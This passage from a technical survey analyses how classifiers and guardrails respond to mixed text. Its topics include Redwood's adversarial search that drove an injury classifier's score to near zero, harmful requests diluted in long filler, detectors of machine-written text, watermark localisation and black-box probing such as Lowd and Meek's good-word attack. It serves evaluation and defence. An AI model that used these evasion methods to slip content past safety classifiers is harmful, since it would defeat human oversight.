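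Dilution seems a poor explanation for the exploding-eyes example. The seven words that state the injury make up about a tenth of the snippet, but many ordinary snippets must also mention an injury in only a few words, and the classifier caught nearly all of those.

In the paper's log of a single attack, the choice of words also seems to have mattered more than the amount. The original text, a story about searching through a hundred bodies, scored 67%. Replacing words using the tool's suggestions lowered the score to 6.6%. The attacker then typed an extra clause about finding a survivor, which raised it to 11%, and more replacements lowered it to 0.6%. A second handwritten ending, which mentioned an attack, raised the score to 7.2%. Further replacements changed the attack to smuggling across a border and lowered the score to 0.3%. After 23 minutes it was 0.2%.

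The military jargon arose in the same way. dmz explains that the search replaced the words in the man's outburst over several passes, each time choosing the substitutes that lowered the score most. The passage is therefore both out of genre and misleading, and the example can't show which property lowered the score. Perhaps the classifier was trained on few death scenes that mention naval equipment, or the search may have found particular words that indicated safety and happened to be military.

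One informal check suggests that the problem was not limited to one small model. In a comment under dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also failed to find an injury in the exploding-eyes passage when asked directly, but succeeded when he had it work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas replied that an attack aimed at one model needn't fool another, and that it is more useful to ask how easily someone can find a failure in whichever model is being used. GPT-3's mistake on the direct question is still interesting, but it concerns only one passage.

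To separate the effect of genre from that of word choice, a researcher could take a few hundred plain injury sentences and attach three kinds of text of equal length: ordinary fiction, real military writing not selected for its score, and military writing altered with the tool. If the unaltered military text lowered recall more than the fiction did, the change of genre would be responsible. The Redwood team did not make this comparison.

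### False alarms on unfamiliar text

The same classifiers sometimes rejected every continuation of a story. For each of 5,000 story openings, the system sampled up to 100 continuations and kept the first that passed. Ziegler and colleagues list about thirty openings for which one of the four classifiers rejected all the continuations. Most of these openings describe violence or illness already under way, such as a minotaur's charge, so nearly any next sentence might involve someone being hurt.

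Two of the openings read like encyclopedia entries rather than narrative. One explains atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart rhythm, and the other, which still has a footnote number in it, explains why some people have eyes of different colours. Neither mentions a patient, so it is unlikely that 100 continuations would all describe someone being injured, and some of the rejections were probably false alarms.

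The cause could still be subject matter. Both passages are about medical conditions, and a story that mentions heart attacks or disease is more likely to contain an injury. An encyclopedia entry about bridges would be a better test. Each opening also worked against only one of the four classifiers, which is weak evidence of a general flaw. The false-positive rate of about 25% doesn't resolve this either, because it comes from fan fiction and could be much higher or lower for legal contracts.

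A classifier could avoid guessing if it had a third answer for text unlike its training data. Ziegler told Filan that a program could automatically remove some texts too strange for the story generator to have written. His team decided against limiting the attacks this way, partly because the extra rule would have hampered the contractors and partly because a generator trying to evade the filter could change what it normally wrote. The idea also suits a general email filter poorly, because people do email each other unusual texts such as knitting patterns. If the program averaged strangeness over the whole input, a short odd passage in a long ordinary email would barely raise the score.

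### Pages that mix genres naturally

Many web pages change genre with no attacker involved. A fan-fiction page may open with a chatty author's note, continue with the story and end with another note. Ziegler and colleagues removed most of these notes before sampling their test snippets, using simple rules such as treating "a/n" as a sign of one. They left the notes in when they trained the sentence-writing model.

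This cleaning makes sense for a story filter, but it means the reported recall applies mainly to the story part of the page. Whole pages also include author's notes, which were rare in the data used to measure recall. The paper gives one miss rate for all fan fiction and no separate rate for snippets that cross from a note into a story, so it can't show whether mixed pages are harder to classify than uniform ones.

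When a program sorts pages by genre, the correct answer may also be unclear. Suppose a recipe page has 900 words about the cook's grandmother and 300 words of ingredients and method. A person labelling it by word count would call it a memoir, but one labelling it by purpose would call it a recipe. If the program must choose one label, it may appear wrong only because the labeller preferred the other rule. A program that can give a page two labels avoids this problem, provided the people who labelled its training data could also give two.

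Splitting the page would keep the memoir and the recipe from affecting each other's scores, but it wouldn't make either one more familiar to the program. An injury classifier trained on adventure stories could still mistake "slice the breast thinly" for an injury, even if it scored the recipe alone. Splitting can also remove context that a passage needs, since only a reader who knows what John promised would recognize his text message about snow as an injury.

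### Unfamiliar surroundings in current guardrails

The injury classifier dates from 2022 and had 304 million parameters. The closest evidence for current guardrails is Chen and colleagues' comparison of fillers, in which a change of genre seemed to help detection. Harmful requests were easier to detect among computer code than among chatbot conversation, although code is less similar to the requests in style.

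This doesn't contradict the Redwood examples. Nobody had searched for code that would lower a guardrail's score, whereas the researchers at Redwood chose their military vocabulary for that purpose. Together, the results suggest that unfamiliar surrounding text does little to hide an excerpt from a classifier unless someone has searched for text that will. This reading is tentative because the two projects tested different models on different tasks.

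We also can't tell from recall alone why the guardrails did better with code. They may have detected the English request more easily, or they may have been more likely to flag anything containing code. In the second case, they would also raise more false alarms on harmless mixtures. Code may not have been a new genre for them, because developers build guardrails from language models that have usually been trained on a lot of it, even if the later safety training included little.

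## How do detectors of machine-written text judge documents that are partly human?

Suppose a student writes the opening and conclusion of an essay and lets a language model write the middle. Many detectors return a single verdict, "human" or "machine", for the whole essay. As with other mixed texts, the correct verdict depends on the rule being enforced. A lecturer who bans language models would object to a single generated paragraph, while one who only requires students to do most of the writing would not.

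### What the verdict could mean

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, express such rules as a formula. If a is the fraction of a document's tokens that a model wrote, and c is a cut-off, then

label = machine if a ≥ c, otherwise human

Researchers often leave the cut-off c unstated. Two widely used datasets, DetectRL and Mixset, label a document as machine-written whenever a model has revised it, although some of these documents contain no machine-written tokens. The choice of c alone can change how good a detector appears. When Dycke and colleagues moved the cut-off between 10% and 50%, the F1 of one simple detector varied by 0.07 on one dataset and by 0.8 on another.

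A detector could instead estimate the fraction a, which requires no cut-off but doesn't show which parts the model wrote. It could also label each sentence or locate the points in the document where authorship changes. A lecturer can then apply her own rule to the labelled passages.

### Whole-document detectors on real co-writing

To get realistic mixed texts, Dycke and colleagues asked 99 people to write in an editor that logged every edit and every request to a language model. They discarded texts containing long passages pasted from elsewhere. Of the 362 texts left, which averaged 459 words, 95 were written without a model. Because the log shows where every token came from, the researchers could apply any definition of machine-written text afterwards.

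The ten detectors tested include Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which use language models to measure how predictable a text is, and two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram. The table gives results for four of the ten, with the cut-off at 50%.

| Detector | F1, whole documents | False-positive rate | F1, sentences | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.74 | 100% | 0.69 | 100% |
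| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.75 | 96% | 0.69 | 99.8% |
| GPTZero | 0.91 | 12% | 0.87 | 18% |
| Pangram | 0.93 | 16% | 0.85 | 34% |

Seven of the eight non-commercial detectors wrongly flagged about 96% or more of the mostly human documents as machine-written. Their F1 of about 0.74 is the same as a program would get by flagging every document, because about 59% of the documents count as machine-written at this cut-off.

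For some of these detectors, the threshold was the main problem. Log Rank, for example, had an AUROC of 0.825, meaning it scored a mostly machine-written document higher than a mostly human one about four times out of five. A better threshold would therefore help Log Rank, but not Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC of 0.425 is worse than chance.

The commercial detectors did much better, and their developers had trained them on mixed texts as well as pure ones. Their false-positive rates may be unfairly high, because Dycke and colleagues counted a verdict of "mixed" as "machine". If a model had written 30% of a document and a detector correctly called it mixed, they would count that as a false positive.

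Errors on sentences also distort estimates of the machine-written fraction. If a detector flags a fraction r of machine-written sentences and a fraction f of human ones, and the true machine-written share is p, it will on average report

reported share = rp + f(1 − p)

If the detector flags 90% of machine-written text (r) and 18% of human text (f), it would report a wholly human essay as 18% machine-written and an evenly mixed one as 54%. Anyone who knows both rates can solve the equation for p, the true machine-written share, but the rates may differ for another genre or language model.

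### Labelling every token

Authorship usually stays the same from one sentence to the next. Sequence labelling uses this regularity, which detectors miss when they judge each sentence alone. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) presents a typical sequence-labelling program. Despite the paper's title, the program labels tokens rather than whole sentences, so it can place a boundary in the middle of a sentence.

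A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called features, that represent the token and its context. A smaller network then processes these features in both directions to detect patterns in their order. A final layer uses the result to compute two scores for each token, one for "human" and one for "machine".

The program could simply choose the higher score for each token, but then one odd word would create two false boundaries. A conditional random field (CRF) prevents many of these errors by scoring the whole sequence of labels:

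total = Σ e(yₜ) + Σ k(yₜ, yₜ₊₁)

Here yₜ is the label of token t, e is that token's score for the label, and k is a score for each pair of neighbouring labels. The program learns k from the training documents. If those documents contain long passages by a single author, a switch of author will usually lower the total.

Suppose a text has seven words whose scores favour "machine" over "human" by −3, −2, +1, −2, −3, +3 and +2, and each switch between labels subtracts 2 points. If the CRF labelled every word by its own score, the third, sixth and seventh words would be "machine". They add 6 points, but the three switches subtract 6, so the total is 0. If only the last two words are "machine", they add 5 points and the single switch subtracts 2, so the total is 3. The CRF therefore labels the third word "human", even though that word's own score favours "machine".

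There are 2ⁿ ways to label n tokens as "human" or "machine", but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It goes through the text once and, at each token, keeps only the highest-scoring labeling that ends in "human" and the highest-scoring one that ends in "machine".

The switching penalty can also make a program overlook short insertions. In this example, a machine-written passage in the middle of a human text needs more than 4 points of evidence to get its own label. A program trained on documents that rarely change author may learn a high penalty, which makes such oversights more likely.

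### Token accuracy and boundary accuracy

A labeller can label nearly every word correctly and still divide the document badly. For example, a 100-word document has one true boundary if a person wrote the first 60 words and a model wrote the other 40.

| The labeller's mistake | Words labelled correctly | Boundaries reported | True boundary found exactly? | Best overlap with the machine-written passage |
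|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the machine-written passage five words late | 95% | 1 | No | 0.88 |
| Labels word 30 "machine" | 99% | 3 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Labels word 80 "human" | 99% | 3 | Yes | 0.50 |

The overlap is the number of words the true and reported passages share, divided by the number of words that belong to either. In the last row, a single mislabeled word barely lowers token accuracy, but it splits the machine-written passage in two, and the longer piece covers only half of the original. Starting the passage five words late lowers token accuracy more, yet a reader would probably find that result more useful. A test that accepts only exact boundaries would score the late start as a complete failure.

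### Results on spliced documents

Most studies use mixtures that researchers made by joining human and machine text. Teja and colleagues tested their labeller on two such collections. In one, M4GT, each text begins with human writing and ends with machine writing, and the labeller misplaced the boundary by an average of 8.5 words. The best earlier trained system was off by an average of 15.6 words. Without three adjustments to the training procedure, the new labeller's average error was 19.9 words, so the labeller's design alone doesn't explain the improvement.

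The other collection consists of student essays with one to three boundaries. The labeller assigned 98.7% of tokens correctly, but its F1 for boundaries was only 0.81. Earlier trained systems scored 0.58 and 0.65, though this comparison is partly unfair. The measure comes from a method that always proposes three boundaries, so that method cannot score above 0.5 on an essay with only one. The earlier systems scored about 0.45 on such essays, close to that limit. The new labeller scored 0.70, so it must often have proposed fewer than three.

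*Mixture of Detectors* (Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues, 2025) used 46,830 texts with three mixing patterns. A model continued a human opening in 20,000 of them and wrote an opening for a human ending in 16,955. In the other 9,875, it replaced sentences scattered through a human text. The best labeller combined the same components as Teja and colleagues' labeller and classified 98.95% of tokens correctly. The study reports neither boundary accuracy nor separate results for each pattern, so it doesn't show whether scattered sentences were harder to find than long blocks.

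*DAMASHA* (Teja, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) reused these texts, added the two collections from the sentence-level study, and altered them all to mislead detectors. The alterations were misspellings, look-alike characters, invisible characters, changed punctuation, swapped upper and lower case, and a combination of all five. The originals and altered versions total 671,013 texts. The three studies share a first author and many texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

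The next table compares the trained labellers with three existing detectors. GPTZero can label individual sentences. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT judge whole documents, so the researchers applied them to one sentence or short span at a time. The last column gives the fraction of machine-written passages that matched a reported passage with an overlap of at least 0.5.

| Method | M4GT, average boundary error in words | Student essays, boundary F1 | DAMASHA, passages matched |
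|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained labeller | 8.5 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Binoculars | 42.4 | 0.61 | 24% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48.9 | 0.55 | 21% |
| GPTZero | Not tested | Not tested | 14% |

The trained labellers score highest in every comparison, but their training texts came from the same collections as the test texts. Familiarity with particular language models doesn't seem to explain much of their lead. When DAMASHA left one model's texts out of the training data and tested on those, the fraction of passages matched at the looser overlap threshold of 0.3 fell only from 45% to between 40% and 44%.

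The whole-document detectors' low scores on DAMASHA aren't entirely due to mixing either. Lekkala and colleagues tested similar alterations on unmixed text. Binoculars caught 68% of machine-written texts before alteration and fewer than 1% after, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 98% before and 21% after.

The DAMASHA labeller assigned 98% of tokens correctly but matched fewer than half of the passages. Teja and colleagues say that a shift of one or two tokens is enough for a passage to count as wrong, but this can't be the main reason when the required overlap is 0.5. A 20-token passage shifted by two tokens still has an overlap of 18/22, or 0.82. Stray errors that split long passages, as in the invented document, could account for some of the gap. The paper also reports a "relaxed" accuracy of 82% at the same overlap of 0.5, without explaining why it is so much higher than the 44% in the main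 results.

It is also unclear how much the alterations hurt the labeller. At an overlap of 0.3, it matched 47% of passages in unaltered texts and 46% in the whole collection, six sevenths of which is altered, which suggests that the alterations did almost no harm. But the separate results for the five basic alterations are between 31% and 36%. Even a perfect score on the combined alteration would not raise the average to 46%, so the separate results probably come from a differently trained model or different test texts.

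### How long a passage has to be

Fast-DetectGPT's score is an average over tokens, and an average over few tokens is noisy. A ten-word sentence may look machine-written by chance, while a 300-word passage rarely does. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, therefore look for places where the average score changes, instead of deciding about each sentence by itself. For a possible boundary with n₁ sentences before it and n₂ after it, whose average scores are m₁ and m₂, they compute

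C = √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × |m₁ − m₂|

The program searches for short stretches of text in which C exceeds a threshold, puts a boundary where C is highest, and repeats the search on both sides. If the average scores before and after the boundary differ by 1 in a text of 16 sentences, a boundary after the eighth sentence gives C = 2, but one after the second gives C = 1.3. A refined version gives longer sentences more weight because their scores are less noisy.

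Li and colleagues also derive a condition for finding the boundaries reliably. If d is the difference between the average scores of human and machine sentences, L the number of sentences in the shortest passage, σ the largest noise level of any sentence's score and N the number of sentences in the document, then

d²L ≥ constant × σ² log N

Halving d quadruples the minimum passage length. A better detector of single sentences therefore helps a great deal, as does a clear difference in style between the model and the writer.

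In the researchers' main experiment, language models rewrote part of 100 human documents from each of three collections, so that each document had one boundary between human and machine text. The researchers measured errors with WindowDiff, which slides a window along the text and counts how often the predicted number of boundaries inside it is wrong, so a perfect score is 0.

| Method | Wikipedia answers | News | Stories |
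|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each sentence alone | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Weighted change-point detection | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| TextTiling, which looks for changes of topic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Judging sentences alone produced far too many boundaries, on average more than 13 per story instead of one. The change-point method did better. TextTiling, in the last row, reported no boundary in any document, so its scores are a baseline that a program could reach without analyzing the text. On stories, the change-point method reported between three and four boundaries on average and scored only slightly better than this baseline.

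### When the signal is known

The detectors described so far rely on differences in style that may be small or may change with the next model. A watermark is a signal that a model's owner adds to its output, so a detector with the secret key can check for that specific signal. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark developed at Meta that hides the signal in the choice of words.

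A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In the basic scheme behind TextSeal, the secret key and the three preceding tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the largest R^(1/p), where p is its probability. Each token still has its original chance of selection over all possible keys, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high R. The detector recomputes these numbers and adds them up:

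score = −Σ ln(1 − Rₜ)

In unmarked text, the average and standard deviation of every term are both 1. In marked text the average is higher, especially where the model had several plausible words to choose from. The detector can therefore calculate a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. In a test on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, the false-alarm rate never exceeded the limit the researchers had set.

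Unmarked tokens add noise to this score without adding evidence. If a document of n tokens contains w marked ones with an average term of μ, its score exceeds the expected value by about w(μ − 1), while chance variation has a standard deviation of roughly √n. The signal, measured in standard deviations, is

z = w(μ − 1) / √n

On their own, 400 watermarked tokens with an average score of 1.4 give z = 8, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. If the rest of the document is unmarked, z falls to 4 at 1,600 tokens, 2 at 6,400, and about 1.5 at 12,000. Unmarked text would reach 1.5 about 7% of the time. As the document grows, mean pooling loses a target at the same rate if its threshold varies with length, and faster if the threshold is fixed.

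TextSeal also searches for marked regions, using overlapping windows whose lengths double from a minimum of 50 tokens. A 12,000-token document has about 960 such windows, and some will score high by chance, so the program multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows. It also tests the whole document and runs a test that combines up to five regions. It then takes the lowest of the three p-values and multiplies it by three to correct for having tried three methods.

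Sander and colleagues placed one marked block of 400 tokens in Wikipedia text. The whole-document test gave a p-value above 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. With the search, the p-value was still below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where the block made up 3.3% of the text.

In the other experiment, they kept the document at 8,000 tokens and split the 400 marked tokens into one, two, three or five equal fragments. The whole-document test gave a p-value of about 0.1 in every case, because it doesn't depend on where the marked tokens are. The search found the watermark when there were up to three fragments but lost much of its power with five, each about 80 tokens long. In the invented example, the full block has a z-score of 8, but an 80-token fragment has a z-score of only 3.6. The program also has to correct for many more possible combinations of windows.

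The researchers generated the marked text at a setting that strengthens the watermark, so text from ordinary use may need longer blocks. They also argue that the search would find 800 marked tokens split into five fragments in a 100,000-token document, with an average term of 1.2. This seems too optimistic, because each 160-token fragment would have a z-score of only about 2.5, and dozens of the document's roughly 8,000 windows would reach that by chance.

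### Spliced text and real co-writing

Researchers usually build mixed documents in blocks. In *HACo-Det* (2025), for example, a model rewrites a random run of sentences in a human text, then another run. People who write with a model alternate with it much more often. The texts that Dycke and colleagues logged averaged 23 boundaries, compared with 2.75 in the student essays. (The counts that Teja and colleagues give for those essays imply 1.75, so 23 and 2.75 may be numbers of passages.) Either way, passages in the logged texts averaged only about 20 words.

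That is very little evidence for any method. Even with the watermark in the invented example, a 20-token passage would have a z of only 1.8. *Team "better_call_claude"* (2025), a paper on detecting style changes, cites earlier research that found the same difficulties in hybrid texts: frequent changes of author, later edits, and few stylistic clues in short passages. A labeller trained on essays with at most three boundaries may also have learned to predict fewer changes of author than real co-writing contains.

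Spliced documents aren't always easier, however. When Dycke and colleagues ranked whole documents with Log Rank, its AUROC was 0.825 on their logged texts but 0.71 on the student essays. The logged texts include many that people wrote entirely alone, which probably makes the ranking easier. Nobody has yet tested how well the DAMASHA labeller or its relatives locate boundaries in logged co-writing, but Li and colleagues' method placed boundaries better than the alternatives in real stories and essays written with a model. The newest change-point method, *LA-CPD* (2026), still depends on the quality of its underlying detector and has difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of text.

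Some passages have no clear author. If a student writes a sentence and a model corrects its grammar, the words may be mostly hers and the phrasing partly the model's. Li and colleagues included a third label for jointly written sentences in their test on real co-writing, but their theory assumes that every passage is entirely human-written or entirely machine-written.

Many universities would allow the grammar correction, so Dycke and colleagues also tested a rule that permits machine-written sentences if the writer had only asked the model to polish the language. Under this rule, GPTZero's F1 for sentences fell from 0.87 to 0.26 and Pangram's from 0.85 to 0.25. A detector that has only the sentence cannot determine whether a student asked for a correction or an argument, because both requests could produce the same sentence.

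## What can be learned about a classifier by mixing texts on purpose?

A researcher who can submit texts to a classifier but can't inspect its weights can learn a lot about it from mixtures. She changes a mixture in small, known steps and records the verdict after each one. When the verdict flips, the inputs just before and after the change are on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

### From legitimate mail to spam, one word at a time

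Lowd and Meek used this method to compile good-word lists for a spammer who can send test messages. Their procedure starts with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks. It changes the legitimate message one word at a time, first removing words that don't occur in the spam and then adding words that occur only in the spam, and checks the verdict after each change. The verdict must eventually flip, because the fully changed message contains exactly the spam's words. The procedure stops at the first version the filter blocks and returns it with the previous version, which differs by one word.

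If a filter adds up word weights, a spammer can use such a pair to find words that help a message pass. Suppose the last word has a weight of 0.4 and takes the message from 0.3 below the threshold to 0.1 above it. Any word with a weight below −0.1 will get the blocked version through. The spammer can therefore add each dictionary word to that version in turn and keep the ones that change the verdict. In over 60% of Lowd and Meek's trials, this method found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages.

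The spammer can also use the pair to compare weights. The spammer adds one spam word and one good word to the barely blocked message. If the message passes, the good word has the larger weight. (The paper's prose reverses this rule, but its pseudocode is correct.) The spammer can find the strongest good words by making many such comparisons.

If the last word has a very large weight, the blocked version is far above the threshold, and few or no single words can bring it back below. Lowd and Meek found this rare and suggest starting again with another pair of messages.

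In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion work, Lowd and Meek prove that a spammer can always get his spam past a linear filter that records only whether each word is present, using fewer than twice the minimum number of word changes. He needs one blocked message, one legitimate message that passed, and a reasonable number of queries. He starts with all the changes that would turn his spam into the legitimate message. He then drops any he doesn't need, and replaces two changes with a single new one wherever that still gets the message through.

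To see why this works, suppose the best disguise takes five changes and his takes ten. His two weakest changes contribute at most a fifth of his total, while the strongest change in the best disguise contributes at least a fifth of what is needed. He could therefore swap the two for the one, so he hasn't finished. (If he already uses that change, the same argument applies to the changes that the two disguises don't share.)

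### Why the pair reveals less about a neural classifier

Changing a passed text word by word into a blocked one flips the verdict at some step, whatever the classifier. In a linear filter, the word changed at that step has the same weight in every other message, but in a neural network its effect depends on the words around it.

In one example from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues tested a question-answering program by repeatedly removing the least important word from a question about which company had won a free advertisement. At one step "advertisement" was the most important word left, but after they removed one other word, it became the least important. A list of good words found in one message may therefore fail in the next.

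The halfway texts are also a problem because they jumble words from two unrelated emails. A neural classifier was probably never trained on anything similar, so the flip may reflect its response to gibberish more than its response to spam. Swapping whole sentences keeps the halfway texts readable but locates the boundary less precisely.

### Response curves

A response curve shows how the score or recall changes with the target share while everything else stays fixed. Its shape gives a clue to the pooling rule. In the earlier example, where the target scores +6 and the filler −2, mean pooling gives a straight line and max pooling gives a flat line at +6. The scores should again be log-odds.

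A recall curve is harder to interpret. If 100 documents each flip from "flagged" to "not flagged" at a different target share, recall declines smoothly even though each verdict changes abruptly. The share at which each document flips is therefore worth recording along with the average.

Chen and colleagues plotted recall against target share for their guardrails. As the share fell from above 50% to below 0.5%, recall dropped from 73.7% to 31.7% for prompts and from 83.5% to 33.6% for responses. Input length also changed along this curve. The shortest inputs have 256 words, so a target above 50% must have at least 128 words. A share below 0.5% in an input that short would mean a target of one word, so the low end of the curve consists mainly of very long inputs.

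### Joining two passages

The additivity test for two misleading passages also works for any passages A and B. If the researcher joins them with no other text around them, an additive classifier gives

z(AB) = z(A) + z(B) − c

where c is the score of an empty text. Two passages that both point towards the same verdict give the clearest result. The table assumes equal lengths, uniform scores within each passage and c = 0.

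| Pooling rule | A scores 3, B scores 1 | A followed by a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 2.76 | 3 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |

A joined score below 1 or above 4 would fit none of these rules and would mean that the passages interact. This could happen if A is a threat and B is a note that the threat comes from a film script. The copy test can miss an additive filter, because a filter that records only whether a word is present gives the same score for one copy or two.

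Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues ran the joining test on two film-review classifiers in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024). The score of the joined text was the sum of the separate scores for naive Bayes, but not for BERT, a transformer from 2018.

They also used a text that repeats one word to prove that a simplified transformer can't be additive. An additive classifier's score would rise with each copy of the word. In the transformer, the attention weights sum to one and every copy contributes the same value, so the weighted average is the same for one copy or fifty.

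The proof leaves out the information about word positions that real transformers receive, so Leemann and colleagues checked the result on unmodified models. They trained several models on short texts generated from a ten-word vocabulary, where the correct log-odds for each text were the sum of its word weights. When they repeated the word "perfect", a simple neural network without attention followed the rising sum fairly well, but the transformers' scores hardly changed, however many layers they had.

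Current guardrails seem to behave similarly. In Chen and colleagues' test with repeated targets, most models' margins stayed level or rose only slightly between the shortest and longest inputs, whereas an additive classifier's margin would have grown roughly 128-fold.

This result affects a common way of explaining a classifier's verdicts, which is to assign each word one number for its contribution. Leemann and colleagues propose two numbers per word, a value and an importance, combined as in single-head attention pooling. In one film review, "the" has a positive value but so little importance that other words easily override it. When the researchers removed up to ten random words from a sentence, their method predicted the new score with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor.

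### Changing the order

If reordering the passages leaves the score unchanged, the classifier may be scoring each passage separately and taking the sum, mean or maximum. If the score changes, the classifier may favour certain positions or cut off the end of the input, or one passage may change how it processes the next. Researchers can test for an effect of position by moving the target passage through identical filler, and can test whether its neighbours matter by keeping it in place and rearranging the other passages around it.

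The direction of a position effect differs between models. Search engines often use embedding models, which turn a document into one list of numbers. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) found that such models did considerably worse when the relevant passage came late in a document. Rerankers, which score documents against a query later in the search, were largely unaffected, as was BM25, a formula based on word counts. But *PosIR* (2026) describes an embedding model with the opposite bias. When the relevant passage was in the middle of a document, the model's relevance score depended relatively little on the first 20% of the text.

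Guardrails also differ in how much a target's position affects recall. In inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words, three of the models that Chen and colleagues tested had recall 38 to 44 points higher for targets at the ends than for targets further in. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard did not have this weakness. WildGuard and ShieldGemma also had similar recall in all positions, but only because they missed nearly every target, which makes an order test uninformative.

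In nearly all its experiments, *The Order Effect* (2025) found that general language models were more vulnerable to reordering when the input was longer. A test on short texts may therefore miss this vulnerability.

### Changing only the separators

The third test keeps the passages and their order and changes only the separator between them, such as a blank line or a row of hyphens. If the verdict changes, the classifier is using layout as evidence. That isn't always a mistake, because quotation marks around an insult can show that the writer is reporting it. The test should therefore use separators that a human reader would treat as equivalent.

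*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols as separators between the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, three open models scored 18 to 29 percentage points higher with the best separator than with the worst. A much larger version of one of these models was no more robust. GPT-4o's score varied by 46 points, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign.

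These figures describe the worst of 30 separators, which is very different from a typical one. GPT-4o's average was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The test also used question-answering models that are about two years old. Still, the results are a good reason to try several separators before attributing a change in score to the passages.

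A classifier may learn to rely on layout and other superficial features because its training examples come from several collections, each with its own look. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined 18 collections used for malicious-prompt classifiers. A simple program could use a language model's internal features to tell which collection a prompt came from with about 96% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. If most of the prompts in one collection are malicious, a classifier can score well by recognising the collection. The result doesn't prove that classifiers do this, and the collections differ in subject matter as well as in appearance.

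### Can a fragment be enough?

Feng and colleagues asked how much of an input a model needs to reach its verdict. They measured the importance of a word as the fall in the model's confidence when they left that word out:

importance of xᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

f is the probability that the model gives to its original answer y. The method deletes low-importance words for as long as the answer stays the same, and tries several deletion orders to find the shortest remaining text.

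One of their three models was a text classifier that labeled a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it or doing neither. They shortened only the second sentence, to an average of 1.5 words, and the model's confidence fell only slightly. In one case, the first sentence was about a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the model labeled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction with 98% confidence. When they cut the second sentence to "dancing", the model still labeled it a contradiction, with 71% confidence.

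When the second sentence followed from the first, people's accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on the shortened versions. The model therefore didn't need the information that people use, but it may still have used the rest of the full sentence. The search accepts any fragment that preserves the model's answer, so it may find one that works only because the model is overconfident about nonsense. Training the model to be unsure about such fragments raised their average length only to 2.2 words and left its accuracy unchanged.

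In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) ran a related test. They shuffled the words of one sentence in inputs that BERT and two similar models had classified correctly. The table gives the models' accuracy on the shuffled inputs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Words shuffled | Three-word blocks shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 51% | 56% |
| Does one text follow from another? | 76% | 85% |
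| Is the film review favourable? | 84% | 91% |
| Does the text answer the question? | 89% | 95% |

Accuracy dropped to chance only on the grammar task. In the other tasks, the words were usually enough without their order. This reflects the tasks as much as the models, since the shuffled sentence "'s thrilling film are performances the" is still recognisably praise. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, showed that even models trained on shuffled text retained some information about the original order, and that a variety of other tasks require this information.

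### What newer models do

Classifiers still depend on vocabulary. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which language model had written a text. For chat models, accuracy was still 88.9% after removing the punctuation and shuffling the words. Word choice is a legitimate clue in that task, but such a classifier could easily misjudge a human passage that contains words a model uses often.

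Newer language models use word order when the task requires it. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models had to restore scrambled expressions. For expressions they could explain well, models restored 18% of the scrambled versions that kept no neighbouring pair intact and 40% of those that kept two. For expressions they explained less well, the figures were 5% and 13%.

The answer also depends on which of the model's internal representations researchers measure. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) shuffled texts in blocks of eight words, then in smaller blocks, then word by word, and compared the representation of each shuffled text with that of the original. For the language model T5, the similarity of context-dependent representations fell from 0.91 to 0.73 as the blocks shrank, while the similarity of averaged representations of separate tokens stayed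 near 0.90. A probe built on such an average could therefore miss differences in word order that affect the context-dependent representations.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) offers a convenient scale for such tests, although it concerns written reasoning rather than classification. If P is the accuracy after shuffling blocks of n words, then

recovery = (P − accuracy with all words shuffled) / (accuracy with only sentences shuffled − accuracy with all words shuffled)

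If a guardrail's accuracy is 60% with shuffled words, 75% with shuffled five-word blocks and 80% with shuffled sentences, the blocks recover three quarters of the difference between shuffling words and shuffling sentences. That guardrail would depend mostly on short phrases.

None of these newer studies tested a guardrail. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) revives the idea behind input reduction by looking for the shortest prompt that preserves a language model's output, but mainly to save computing time and improve accuracy. It is still an open question whether a current guardrail would give the same verdict on a harmful request after it was cut to two words, though anyone with access to a guardrail could test this.

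### Designing a fair test

A good test varies the target share, total length, position, number of fragments and filler genre separately. Using targets of several sizes helps separate the effect of share from that of length, as in this design, which gives the target share for each combination of target size and total length.

| Target passage | 1,600-word input | 6,400-word input | 25,600-word input |
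|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 2.5% | 0.63% | 0.16% |
| 160 words | 10% | 2.5% | 0.63% |
| 640 words | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |

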